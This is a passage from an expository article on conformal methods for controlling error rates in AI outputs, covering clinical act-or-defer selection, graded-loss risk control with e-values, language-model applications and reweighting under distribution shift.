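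Song and colleagues tested the bounds on drug-target pairs, where they stayed above the true error share across the range of cutoffs. Conformal Alignment uses the same kind of p-value, so the bound should also hold for answers and reports. The extra assurance reduces the number of selections, because a cap that holds nine times in ten usually has to be well above the average error share. A user who insists on a cap of 10% will generally get a shorter list than one who accepts an FDR of 10%. Even this bound does not guarantee any single answer, and one that only just made the cutoff is usually more likely to be wrong than one at the top.

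## Clinical predictions: when to act and when to defer

Conformal selection certifies some outputs and leaves the rest to a person. In medicine, a doctor still has to diagnose the patients whose outputs it doesn't certify. *Act or Defer*, a February 2026 preprint by Jin, Moon and Zitnik, proposes a method called StratCP that covers those patients too. StratCP uses a medical foundation model's predictions to divide patients into two groups. The "action arm" contains patients whose predicted diagnosis is reliable enough to act on, with a limit on the FDR. Everyone else goes to the "deferral arm", where the doctor gets a prediction set of possible diagnoses for each patient.

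The method for deciding when to act is conformal selection with a new definition of a good case. A calibration patient counts as a good case if the label the model rates most probable is correct, and the score is the model's confidence in that label. The p-values and the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff then work as they did for drug compounds.

A hospital also has to decide which diagnoses share an error limit. Suppose the method accepts 90 diagnoses of a common condition, two of them wrong, and ten of a rare condition, three of them wrong. Overall, 5% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong, but for the rare condition 30% are. To address this, StratCP can run a separate selection for each label, with its own limit. According to the mims-harvard *StratCP* code repository, the tests used separate limits for three tasks with two to five labels each. Tasks with 30 or 39 labels had one shared limit, which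 gives no guarantee for any single condition.

### Why deferred patients need their own calibration

The deferred patients are the harder cases, where the model's confidence was low or its leading labels were close together. A prediction set calibrated on all patients will tend to miss the true diagnosis more often for them. Suppose standard 95% sets miss the diagnosis for 50 of 1,000 patients, and the system acts on its predictions for 600 patients, only 10 of whom are among those 50. The other 40 misses are among the 400 deferred patients, so their sets contain the true diagnosis only 90% of the time, and these are the only patients for whom the doctor needs a set.

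The HIV shortlist went wrong for the same reason. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, define the guarantee that a user needs in such cases, which they call selection-conditional coverage:

P(the set contains the true answer, given that the case is selected) ≥ 1 − α

A case is "selected" if we focus on it after seeing the data, for almost any reason, such as its having one of the ten highest predictions. In StratCP, the selected cases are the deferred ones.

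To achieve this coverage, Jin and Ren calibrate each set on a reference group of calibration patients. They imagine swapping the deferred patient with each calibration patient in turn, so that the calibration patient becomes the new case, and include those whom the procedure would also have deferred. Because the n + 1 patients are exchangeable, each was equally likely to be the new case. Learning that the new case was deferred rules out everyone whom the procedure would not have deferred in that position, but the rest remain equally likely. The deferred patient is therefore exchangeable with the reference group, and the usual conformal calculation applies within it.

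The swap puts the new patient into the calibration data, where the true diagnosis matters, but nobody knows that patient's diagnosis yet. The method therefore tries each possible diagnosis and keeps those that fit the model's prediction about as well as the reference patients' true diagnoses fit theirs.

A 95% set needs at least 19 reference patients, because with fewer the calculation cannot exclude any label. A model that is confident about nearly everyone could therefore leave too few calibration patients to produce useful sets for the rest. The guarantee is also still an average over deferred patients, so coverage may be worse for some kinds of patient than for others. Jin and Ren note that no method can guarantee coverage for every patient profile with intervals of finite length unless it makes assumptions about the data.

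A set that meets its coverage target can still be awkward to use, because standard methods add labels in order of probability and may combine unrelated conditions that call for different tests. StratCP has an optional step that uses clinical guidelines to score how well pairs of labels go together, for example because they are neighbouring stages of diabetic eye disease or tumours of the same grade. It starts with the most probable label, then adds probable labels that fit those already in the set, stopping at a calibrated cutoff. The coverage guarantee still holds because the calibration uses the new order throughout. However, the guarantee does not limit the set's size, and the set may have to be larger if a related but unlikely label comes before a more probable one.

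### Results on eye disease and brain tumours

Jin, Moon and Zitnik tested StratCP with two foundation models. RETFound learned from 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images, and UNI analyses microscope slides of tissue. Neither gives a diagnosis by itself, so the researchers trained a smaller predictor on top for each task. They set the error limit at 5%.

The main comparison was with standard conformal prediction. *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, by Jin, Moon and Zitnik, defines this as a rule that acts on a patient whenever the 95% prediction set contains a single label. The same kind of rule failed on the HIV compounds.

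On 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected 119.2 patients with an FDR of 0.048, while the standard rule selected 97.5 with an FDR of 0.040. (The fractional patient counts are probably averages over repeated runs.) Both stayed within the FDR limit, but StratCP selected more patients by using more of the allowed error. Of its roughly 22 extra patients, about 20 were diagnosed correctly and two wrongly, an error share of around 8%.

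The standard rule did worse on brain tumours. One task was to predict from a slide whether a tumour has a mutation in the IDH genes, which helps to determine its type. Among the tumours that StratCP called mutant, the FDR was 0.046, compared with 0.096 for the standard rule. The standard rule kept within the limit on eye conditions, but its guarantee of marginal coverage does not ensure that it will.

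The third task was to identify patients with diffuse glioma, a type of brain tumour, who would survive at least 18 months. StratCP was correct for 95.4% of the patients it selected, against 77.7% for a simple threshold on the model's prediction. The simple threshold has no error control, so this gap mostly shows how far the raw predictions fall short of the target. Standard conformal selection is a more informative comparison for StratCP. It selected 2.1 patients on average, while StratCP selected 36.6. With only about 37 patients selected, one additional error raises the error share in a run by almost three percentage points.

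Jin, Moon and Zitnik's project page gives the number of patients selected but not the number tested. Readers therefore cannot use those results to calculate the share of patients deferred, which determines how much work the method saves.

All the tests used existing datasets, including The Cancer Genome Atlas and a public collection of retinal photographs, and no patient's treatment depended on the output. Jin and colleagues list prospective trials as future work. Such trials would also have to account for differences between hospitals. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, reports that conformal sets designed for 95% coverage reached only about 85% in another group of patients.

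Laboratories often follow up a slide with molecular tests, and a reliable diagnosis from the slide alone would make some of them unnecessary. Jin and colleagues estimate that this would save 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 for each case of glioblastoma without an IDH mutation, or about 66,000 days and $12.5 million a year in the United States. That works out to roughly 7,600 patients a year. If 5% of them were misdiagnosed, about 380 people a year would have no molecular test to correct the error. A hospital would have to weigh the harm to them against the savings.

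In a follow-up for ICML 2026, Jin applied StratCP to models trained on electronic health records. The tasks included predicting length of stay, pancreatic cancer and the severity of low platelet counts. The method kept the FDR within its limit for each class, and the gains were largest for rarer, higher-stakes classes.

### When some errors are worse than others

StratCP counts every wrong diagnosis as one error, whether the model confused two neighbouring stages of a disease or missed the disease. In March 2026, Bai and Jin introduced SCoRE, a method for errors that differ in severity. The user defines a loss L for each output, from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst possible. The user does not know a new output's loss when deciding whether to rely on it.

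Bai and Jin offer limits on two quantities. Let ψ be 1 if the user deploys (relies on) an output and 0 otherwise.

Marginal deployment risk = E[ L × ψ ]

Selective deployment risk = E[ total loss of deployed outputs / max(1, outputs deployed) ]

The marginal risk averages the loss over all cases, counting withheld cases as zero. With 200 reports and a limit of 0.05, the expected total loss is at most 10, whether the hospital deploys 20 reports or 150. If it deploys 20, their average loss could be as high as 0.5. This limit suits a user who needs to cap the total harm or cost of errors.

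The selective risk is the average loss per deployed output, so 20 deployed reports would have a total loss of about 1 at the same limit. It suits a user who wants to deploy only low-risk outputs, and it equals the FDR when every loss is either 0 or 1. Bai and Jin consider it more sensible for a diagnostic model that ranks possible diseases for doctors to test in turn. The loss is then how far down the list the true disease appears, and the model is worth using only if it shortens the search.

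### From p-values to e-values

A conformal p-value limits the probability of a yes-or-no error, whereas a graded loss calls for a limit on an expected value. Bai and Jin therefore replace the p-value with a risk-adjusted e-value, a number e calculated for each new case so that

e ≥ 0 and E[ L × e ] ≤ 1

Because the product of the two averages at most 1, a large e is evidence that the loss is small. To control the marginal risk, the user deploys an output when e is at least 1/α. Then α × e is at least 1 for every deployed output, and so

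E[ L × ψ ] ≤ E[ L × α × e ] = α × E[ L × e ] ≤ α

To find such a number, suppose we pool the new case with the n calibration cases, keep those that a predictor rates as safe enough, and add up their losses. Because the cases are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 contributes the same share of this total on average, so the new case's share averages at most 1/(n + 1). Multiplying that share by n + 1 and dividing by the new case's loss, L, gives a suitable e. Since L is unknown, SCoRE uses the smallest e that any value of L between 0 and 1 would produce.

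For the marginal risk, all this reduces to a simple check. The user deploys the new output if

(1 + total loss of calibration cases rated at least as safe) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This is the p-value formula from conformal selection, with a sum of losses in place of a count of bad cases. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the output passes if the calibration cases rated at least as safe have a total loss of 4 or less. Four complete failures would reach that limit, as would forty minor errors with a loss of 0.1 each.

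Controlling the selective risk requires a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. With m new cases, the procedure finds the largest k for which at least k of them have an e-value of m/(α × k) or more, and deploys the predictions for those cases.

### Graded errors in X-ray reports

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on the chest X-ray reports that Gui, Jin and Ren had graded as simply good or bad. They kept the report writer and the 14 CheXbert labels but changed the grading. Each mismatched label adds 1 penalty point if the radiologist's report marks the finding as present, and half a point otherwise. A report that misses two findings gets 2 points, and one with two false alarms gets 1. Both would have passed under the earlier rule, which allowed any two mismatches. For the calculations, Bai and Jin rescaled the points to run from 0 to 1.

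The experiment used 600 X-rays, 100 of them to tune the features that measure the model's uncertainty. Each of 100 runs randomly split the other 500 into 200 for training a predictor of the loss, 100 for calibration and 200 as new cases. On average, both kinds of risk stayed close to their targets, and the method still deployed a useful number of reports. With 100 calibration cases, the left side of the check for marginal risk is always at least 1/101, so no report would pass if the limit were below about 1% of the maximum loss.

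Bai and Jin also tried dividing the e-values by random numbers between 0 and 1, which preserves the guarantee for selective risk and can lengthen the list but never shorten it. In this experiment, the version without this step deployed reports of similar total value with lower error. A hospital would therefore gain little by choosing partly at random which reports its doctors see.

A model could keep its losses down by writing vague reports. To discourage this, the researchers defined a reward of 4 points for each correct label that is definitely present or absent, and 1 point for other matches. Ranking reports by predicted loss relative to predicted reward made no significant difference, probably because it hardly changed their order.

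The grading is still crude, because every missed finding counts the same. Radiologists could give each finding its own weight, and the guarantee would hold as long as they chose the weights before calibration. But a limit on average loss allows a few severe errors if the other reports are good enough. At a selective limit of 0.05, one report in 20 could have the maximum loss if the other 19 were perfect.

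SCoRE also applies to numerical predictions. Bai and Jin sampled 10,000 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and used half of them to train a model that predicts how long a patient will stay. The loss was the squared error, so an error of four days counts 16 times as much as an error of one day. With 1,000 stays for calibration and 1,000 as new cases, the measured risk again stayed close to its target.

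In Bai and Jin's simulations, SCoRE deployed far more cases than methods that add a safety margin to the observed loss, much as COIN does for error rates. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, the formula for one of these methods gives a margin of about 0.06, which alone exceeds a 5% limit. However, these methods provide the same kind of assurance as COIN, while SCoRE's guarantee holds only on average.

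SCoRE only selects which outputs to deploy and has no equivalent of StratCP's deferral arm. StratCP can give a doctor a list of candidate diagnoses because the possible labels are known in advance. Free-text reports have no such list of labels, so when SCoRE withholds a report, the radiologist has to read the X-ray without a calibrated set of alternatives.

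## Wider use with language models and the problem of changing data

Many other researchers now apply conformal methods to language models, with guarantees that cover different things. Conformal Alignment and COIN limit errors among the single answers they accept. Conformal language modeling, which Quach and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples several answers and returns a set that contains at least one acceptable answer at a chosen rate, but the user still has to work out which one is acceptable. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) keeps a single answer but makes it less specific, for example by removing doubtful claims, until what remains is correct at the chosen rate. On factual questions and mathematics problems, this method reached 80–90% correctness and kept most of the original output.

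Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, set error limits for the findings and drug facts that language models extract from medical documents. With a 10% limit on radiology reports, they accepted 80% of Llama 4 Maverick's extractions but only 41% of GPT-4.1's. The two models performed about equally well, but Llama's confidence better separated correct extractions from incorrect ones. Among the accepted extractions, 13.0% were wrong for Llama and 12.4% for GPT-4.1, both above the limit. Shrestha and Kim choose the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate in the calibration data within the limit. Their rule includes neither the +1 correction used in conformal p-values nor COIN's safety margin, and the finite-sample guarantee they state does not follow without some such correction.

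Language models are also used to judge other models' responses. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models pick the best of ten responses, or abstain. The aim was to agree with the human choice in at least 81% of accepted cases, with 90% confidence. Methods that pick directly from all ten met this target in only 48–79% of random splits of the data. The paper's method, which first narrows the ten to a shortlist, met it in more than 90%. The direct methods failed even though random splits keep the data exchangeable, because they assume that disagreement with humans falls as the judge's confidence rises, which often isn't true with ten candidates. COIN needs a similar assumption.

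The evidence for AI agents is thinner than the papers' titles suggest. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) reports tests on single questions, not tasks with many steps. The model answers each question ten times, the answers are ranked by frequency, and a person checks the top answers to a small batch of questions. The resulting prediction sets were meant to contain a correct answer 90% of the time, but they fell short on three of five benchmarks, reaching only 71% on programming problems. Mouzouni attributes the shortfall to problems the model never solves, for which no set of its answers can include a correct one.

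Shrestha and Kim, Li and colleagues, and Mouzouni ran their tests on existing datasets, and none of them reports that a hospital or company relies on the method in daily work. Shrestha and Kim plan to study it in a clinical workflow in the future.

### Where exchangeability breaks down

The guarantees also require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Random splits of a dataset meet this requirement, so they conceal a problem that a working system would face. Jin and Candès (2023) write in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* that exchangeability is "rarely the case in practice". This is the main objection to Jin's programme, and she and Candès raised it a year after the paper that started the programme.

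The examples involve labelled cases that don't represent the new ones. Chemists may favour certain structures when they choose which compounds to test, and only tested compounds can serve as calibration data. A college knows whether students graduated only if it admitted them, so its records reflect past admission policies even if the applicant pool never changes.

New users or topics can cause similar problems. Shrestha and Kim had GPT-4.1 extract facts from 1,000 US drug labels, and another model judged 97.7% of the facts correct. A 5% limit on the overall error rate therefore excluded none of them. In the sections on use in children, however, the figure was only 74.3%, so a pharmacist who consulted the system only about children would get a wrong fact about one time in four.

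Model updates are a problem even if the users and their questions stay the same, because the calibration data record the old model's errors. Mouzouni recommends recalibrating periodically, which takes little work if the labelled questions are still suitable. But a hospital that uses a model through an outside company may not know when to recalibrate.

Conversations violate the assumption in another way. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a discussion article for *The American Statistician*, Xie (2026) points out that users adapt to earlier responses and that tools create feedback loops. A mistake in the second turn can become a premise of the third, so errors come in clusters. A user may therefore learn much less about the error rate from a thousand turns in 50 long conversations than from a thousand separate questions.

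How much reliability is lost depends on how the data change. In the pancreatic-cancer study, coverage fell about ten percentage points short of the target. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that adversarial changes to the context around a question, but not the question itself, cut coverage from 90% to 74%. The loss has no theoretical limit, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, warn that outliers which violate exchangeability lead to "unbounded miscoverage rates".

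*SConU* partly addresses this problem with a significance test of whether the model's uncertainty about a new question fits the pattern in the calibration set. The test should flag questions that leave the model unusually unsure, but it is less likely to flag questions on a new topic that the model gets wrong with its usual confidence.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Jin and Candès address one kind of change, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The chemist's choices produce this kind of shift if they depend only on features that the model's users can also see. The remedy is to give each case a weight:

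w(x) = frequency of input x among new cases / frequency of x among calibration cases

An invented example has two groups. A model drafts X-ray reports, and the calibration archive contains 800 adults and 200 children. Among new patients, half are children. At a certain threshold, the calibration data look like this:

| Group | Calibration cases | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
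| Adults | 800 | 400 | 16 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 |
| Children | 200 | 100 | 30 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 |

Without weights, 46 of the 500 accepted reports (9.2%) are wrong, which is within a 10% limit. For 1,000 new patients, 500 from each group, the same threshold would accept 250 reports on adults, ten of them wrong, and 250 on children, 75 of them wrong. The true error share is 17%.

With weights, the wrong reports count for 16 × 0.625 + 30 × 2.5 = 85 and the accepted reports for 400 × 0.625 + 100 × 2.5 = 500. The estimate is now 85/500 = 17%, which is correct, and the procedure would move to a stricter threshold.

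The weighted p-value applies the same idea to the formula from drug screening:

p = (w(new case) + total weight of bad calibration cases scoring at least as high) / (w(new case) + total weight of all calibration cases)

If every weight is 1, the weighted p-value equals the original conformal p-value. The weighted version keeps the same limit on the probability that a case both is bad and has a small p-value.

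That covers one case at a time, but for a whole list, the original proof for Benjamini-Hochberg relied on positive dependence among p-values that share calibration data. With unequal weights, a p-value can be small merely because the bad calibration cases above it have little weight, and the other p-values may then be larger. Jin and Candès construct an example in which the positive dependence fails, so the proof no longer applies.

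Their replacement, weighted conformalized selection, gives each new case its own cutoff. To decide on case j, the method treats it as one more bad calibration case and recalculates the p-values of all the other new cases. It then sets j's p-value to zero and runs Benjamini-Hochberg. If this run selects R cases, case j passes when its actual p-value is at most α × R/m, where m is the number of new cases.

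R does not depend on j's own p-value. If j is bad, its p-value is also independent of the recalculated ones once we know which cases are in the enlarged calibration pool but not which one is new. The proof therefore does not need positive dependence.

Since R can differ between cases, a final step removes some of those that passed. It finds the largest r for which at least r of them have an R of r or less, and keeps the cases with an R of r or less. This strict version usually selected too few cases in the experiments, so Jin and Candès also offer versions that keep more by first multiplying R by a random number between 0 and 1. All the versions control the FDR at the actual sample size if the weights are correct.

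In practice, the difference from the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure may be small. Jin and Candès prove that applying the ordinary procedure to weighted p-values controls the FDR as the calibration set grows without limit, and it also controlled the FDR in all their experiments. They call it "a reasonable option in practice".

One of those experiments used the HIV compounds again, but compounds that the model rated highly were more likely to enter the calibration data, as they would be if chemists tested the most promising ones first. Over 200 runs, the measured FDR stayed within targets of 10%, 20% and 50%, apart from random fluctuation. However, the researchers knew the weights exactly because they had set the selection probabilities themselves, while a company with an archive built up over decades would have to estimate them.

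Errors in those estimates can be serious. If the hospital believed that 35% of its new patients were children when the true figure was 50%, the weights would be 0.8125 and 1.75, and the estimated error share would be 13.1% instead of 17%. Jin and Candès prove that if no weight is wrong by more than a factor of γ in either direction, the FDR is at most about γ² times its target. Here γ is 1.43, so a 10% target guarantees only that the FDR is at most about 20%. The bound depends on the worst-estimated weight, so a single rare group can make it useless.

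Rare groups also reduce power. If children made up only 1% of 1,000 calibration cases but half of the new ones, each child would have a weight of 50, and no child's p-value could be below 50/1,050, or about 0.048. At a 10% target, Benjamini-Hochberg could then accept a child's report only if it accepted nearly half of all new reports. If the archive contained no children, weighting could not correct for their absence.

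Reweighting also doesn't help if the relation between input and outcome changes. Suppose a new scanner raises the error rate among the accepted reports on children from 30% to 50%, while the mix of patients stays at half and half. The weights are still correct and the estimate is still 17%, but the true error rate is now 27%, and only new labelled cases would reveal the difference.

### How real shifts behave

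Jin has helped to collect evidence against covariate shift as a description of real changes in data. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. The data cover 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. The researchers used the result from one site to predict the result at another, adjusting for differences in participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political ideology.

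The 95% prediction intervals built this way contained the other site's result less than 95% of the time, so covariate shift did not fully explain the differences between sites. In some cases they did worse than unadjusted intervals, because the adjustment made the remaining uncertainty look smaller than it was. The laboratories had all tried to follow the same protocol, so unexplained differences might be larger between, for example, two hospitals with different equipment.

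The paper's second finding is more encouraging. Jin and colleagues split each difference between sites into the covariate shift, which comes from the participants' measured characteristics, and the conditional shift, which remains after accounting for them. They measured the covariate shift as the distance between the two groups' average characteristics, in standard deviations, and the conditional shift on a similar scale, using the standard deviation of whatever the characteristics did not explain. On these scales, the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift.

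This is useful because researchers can measure the covariate shift without knowing the new outcomes. If the characteristics at two sites differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, a researcher can also allow for an unexplained shift of up to 0.2. Intervals with this allowance reached their intended coverage and were much shorter than intervals built for the worst possible shift.

I would be cautious about applying this pattern to AI systems. It comes from experiments in psychology, and Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to settings where sites differ through many small, unplanned deviations. They say it may fail when, for example, one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. A model update is also a single deliberate change, and it can leave the inputs exactly as they were. The measured covariate shift would then be zero however much the errors had increased.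 The intervals are for average effects, and turning them into a limit on the share of errors in a shortlist would need further theory.

### Checking validity over time

Xie argues instead that users should ask whether a guarantee remains valid over a whole stream of interactions, each of which may depend on earlier ones, rather than treat each prompt and response as a separate case. This requires a score for every completed interaction, such as whether a person had to correct the answer, and a rule that raises an alarm when the scores drift from their usual pattern. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate, send cases to people or switch off a feature. The operator may also have to suspend the old guarantee until there is a new one.

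Some of Jin's work suits data that arrive in sequence. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) have language-model agents test the consequences of a scientific hypothesis one after another and multiply the resulting e-values. This method needs no exchangeable calibration set, but it assumes that if the hypothesis is false, no test has a real effect to find, each p-value is valid given the data already used, and the decision to stop depends only on those data. Weaker models can fail to meet these conditions. With a 10% limit on false confirmations, the rate on one biology benchmark was 8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 78% with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

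Xie's article sets out a programme and reports no experiments. Unlike a one-off calibration, monitoring would require a hospital to keep checking a random sample of accepted outputs to obtain the scores, even though outputs are accepted automatically so that nobody has to check them. Suppose it checks 50 a month and raises an alarm if ten or more are wrong. With a true error share of 10%, it would have a false alarm in about 2.5% of months. If the error share doubled to 20%, it would miss the change in the first month about 44% of the time. Larger samples or a rule that adds up evidence across months would do better, but doctors would still have used some reports produced after the error share rose and before the alarm.
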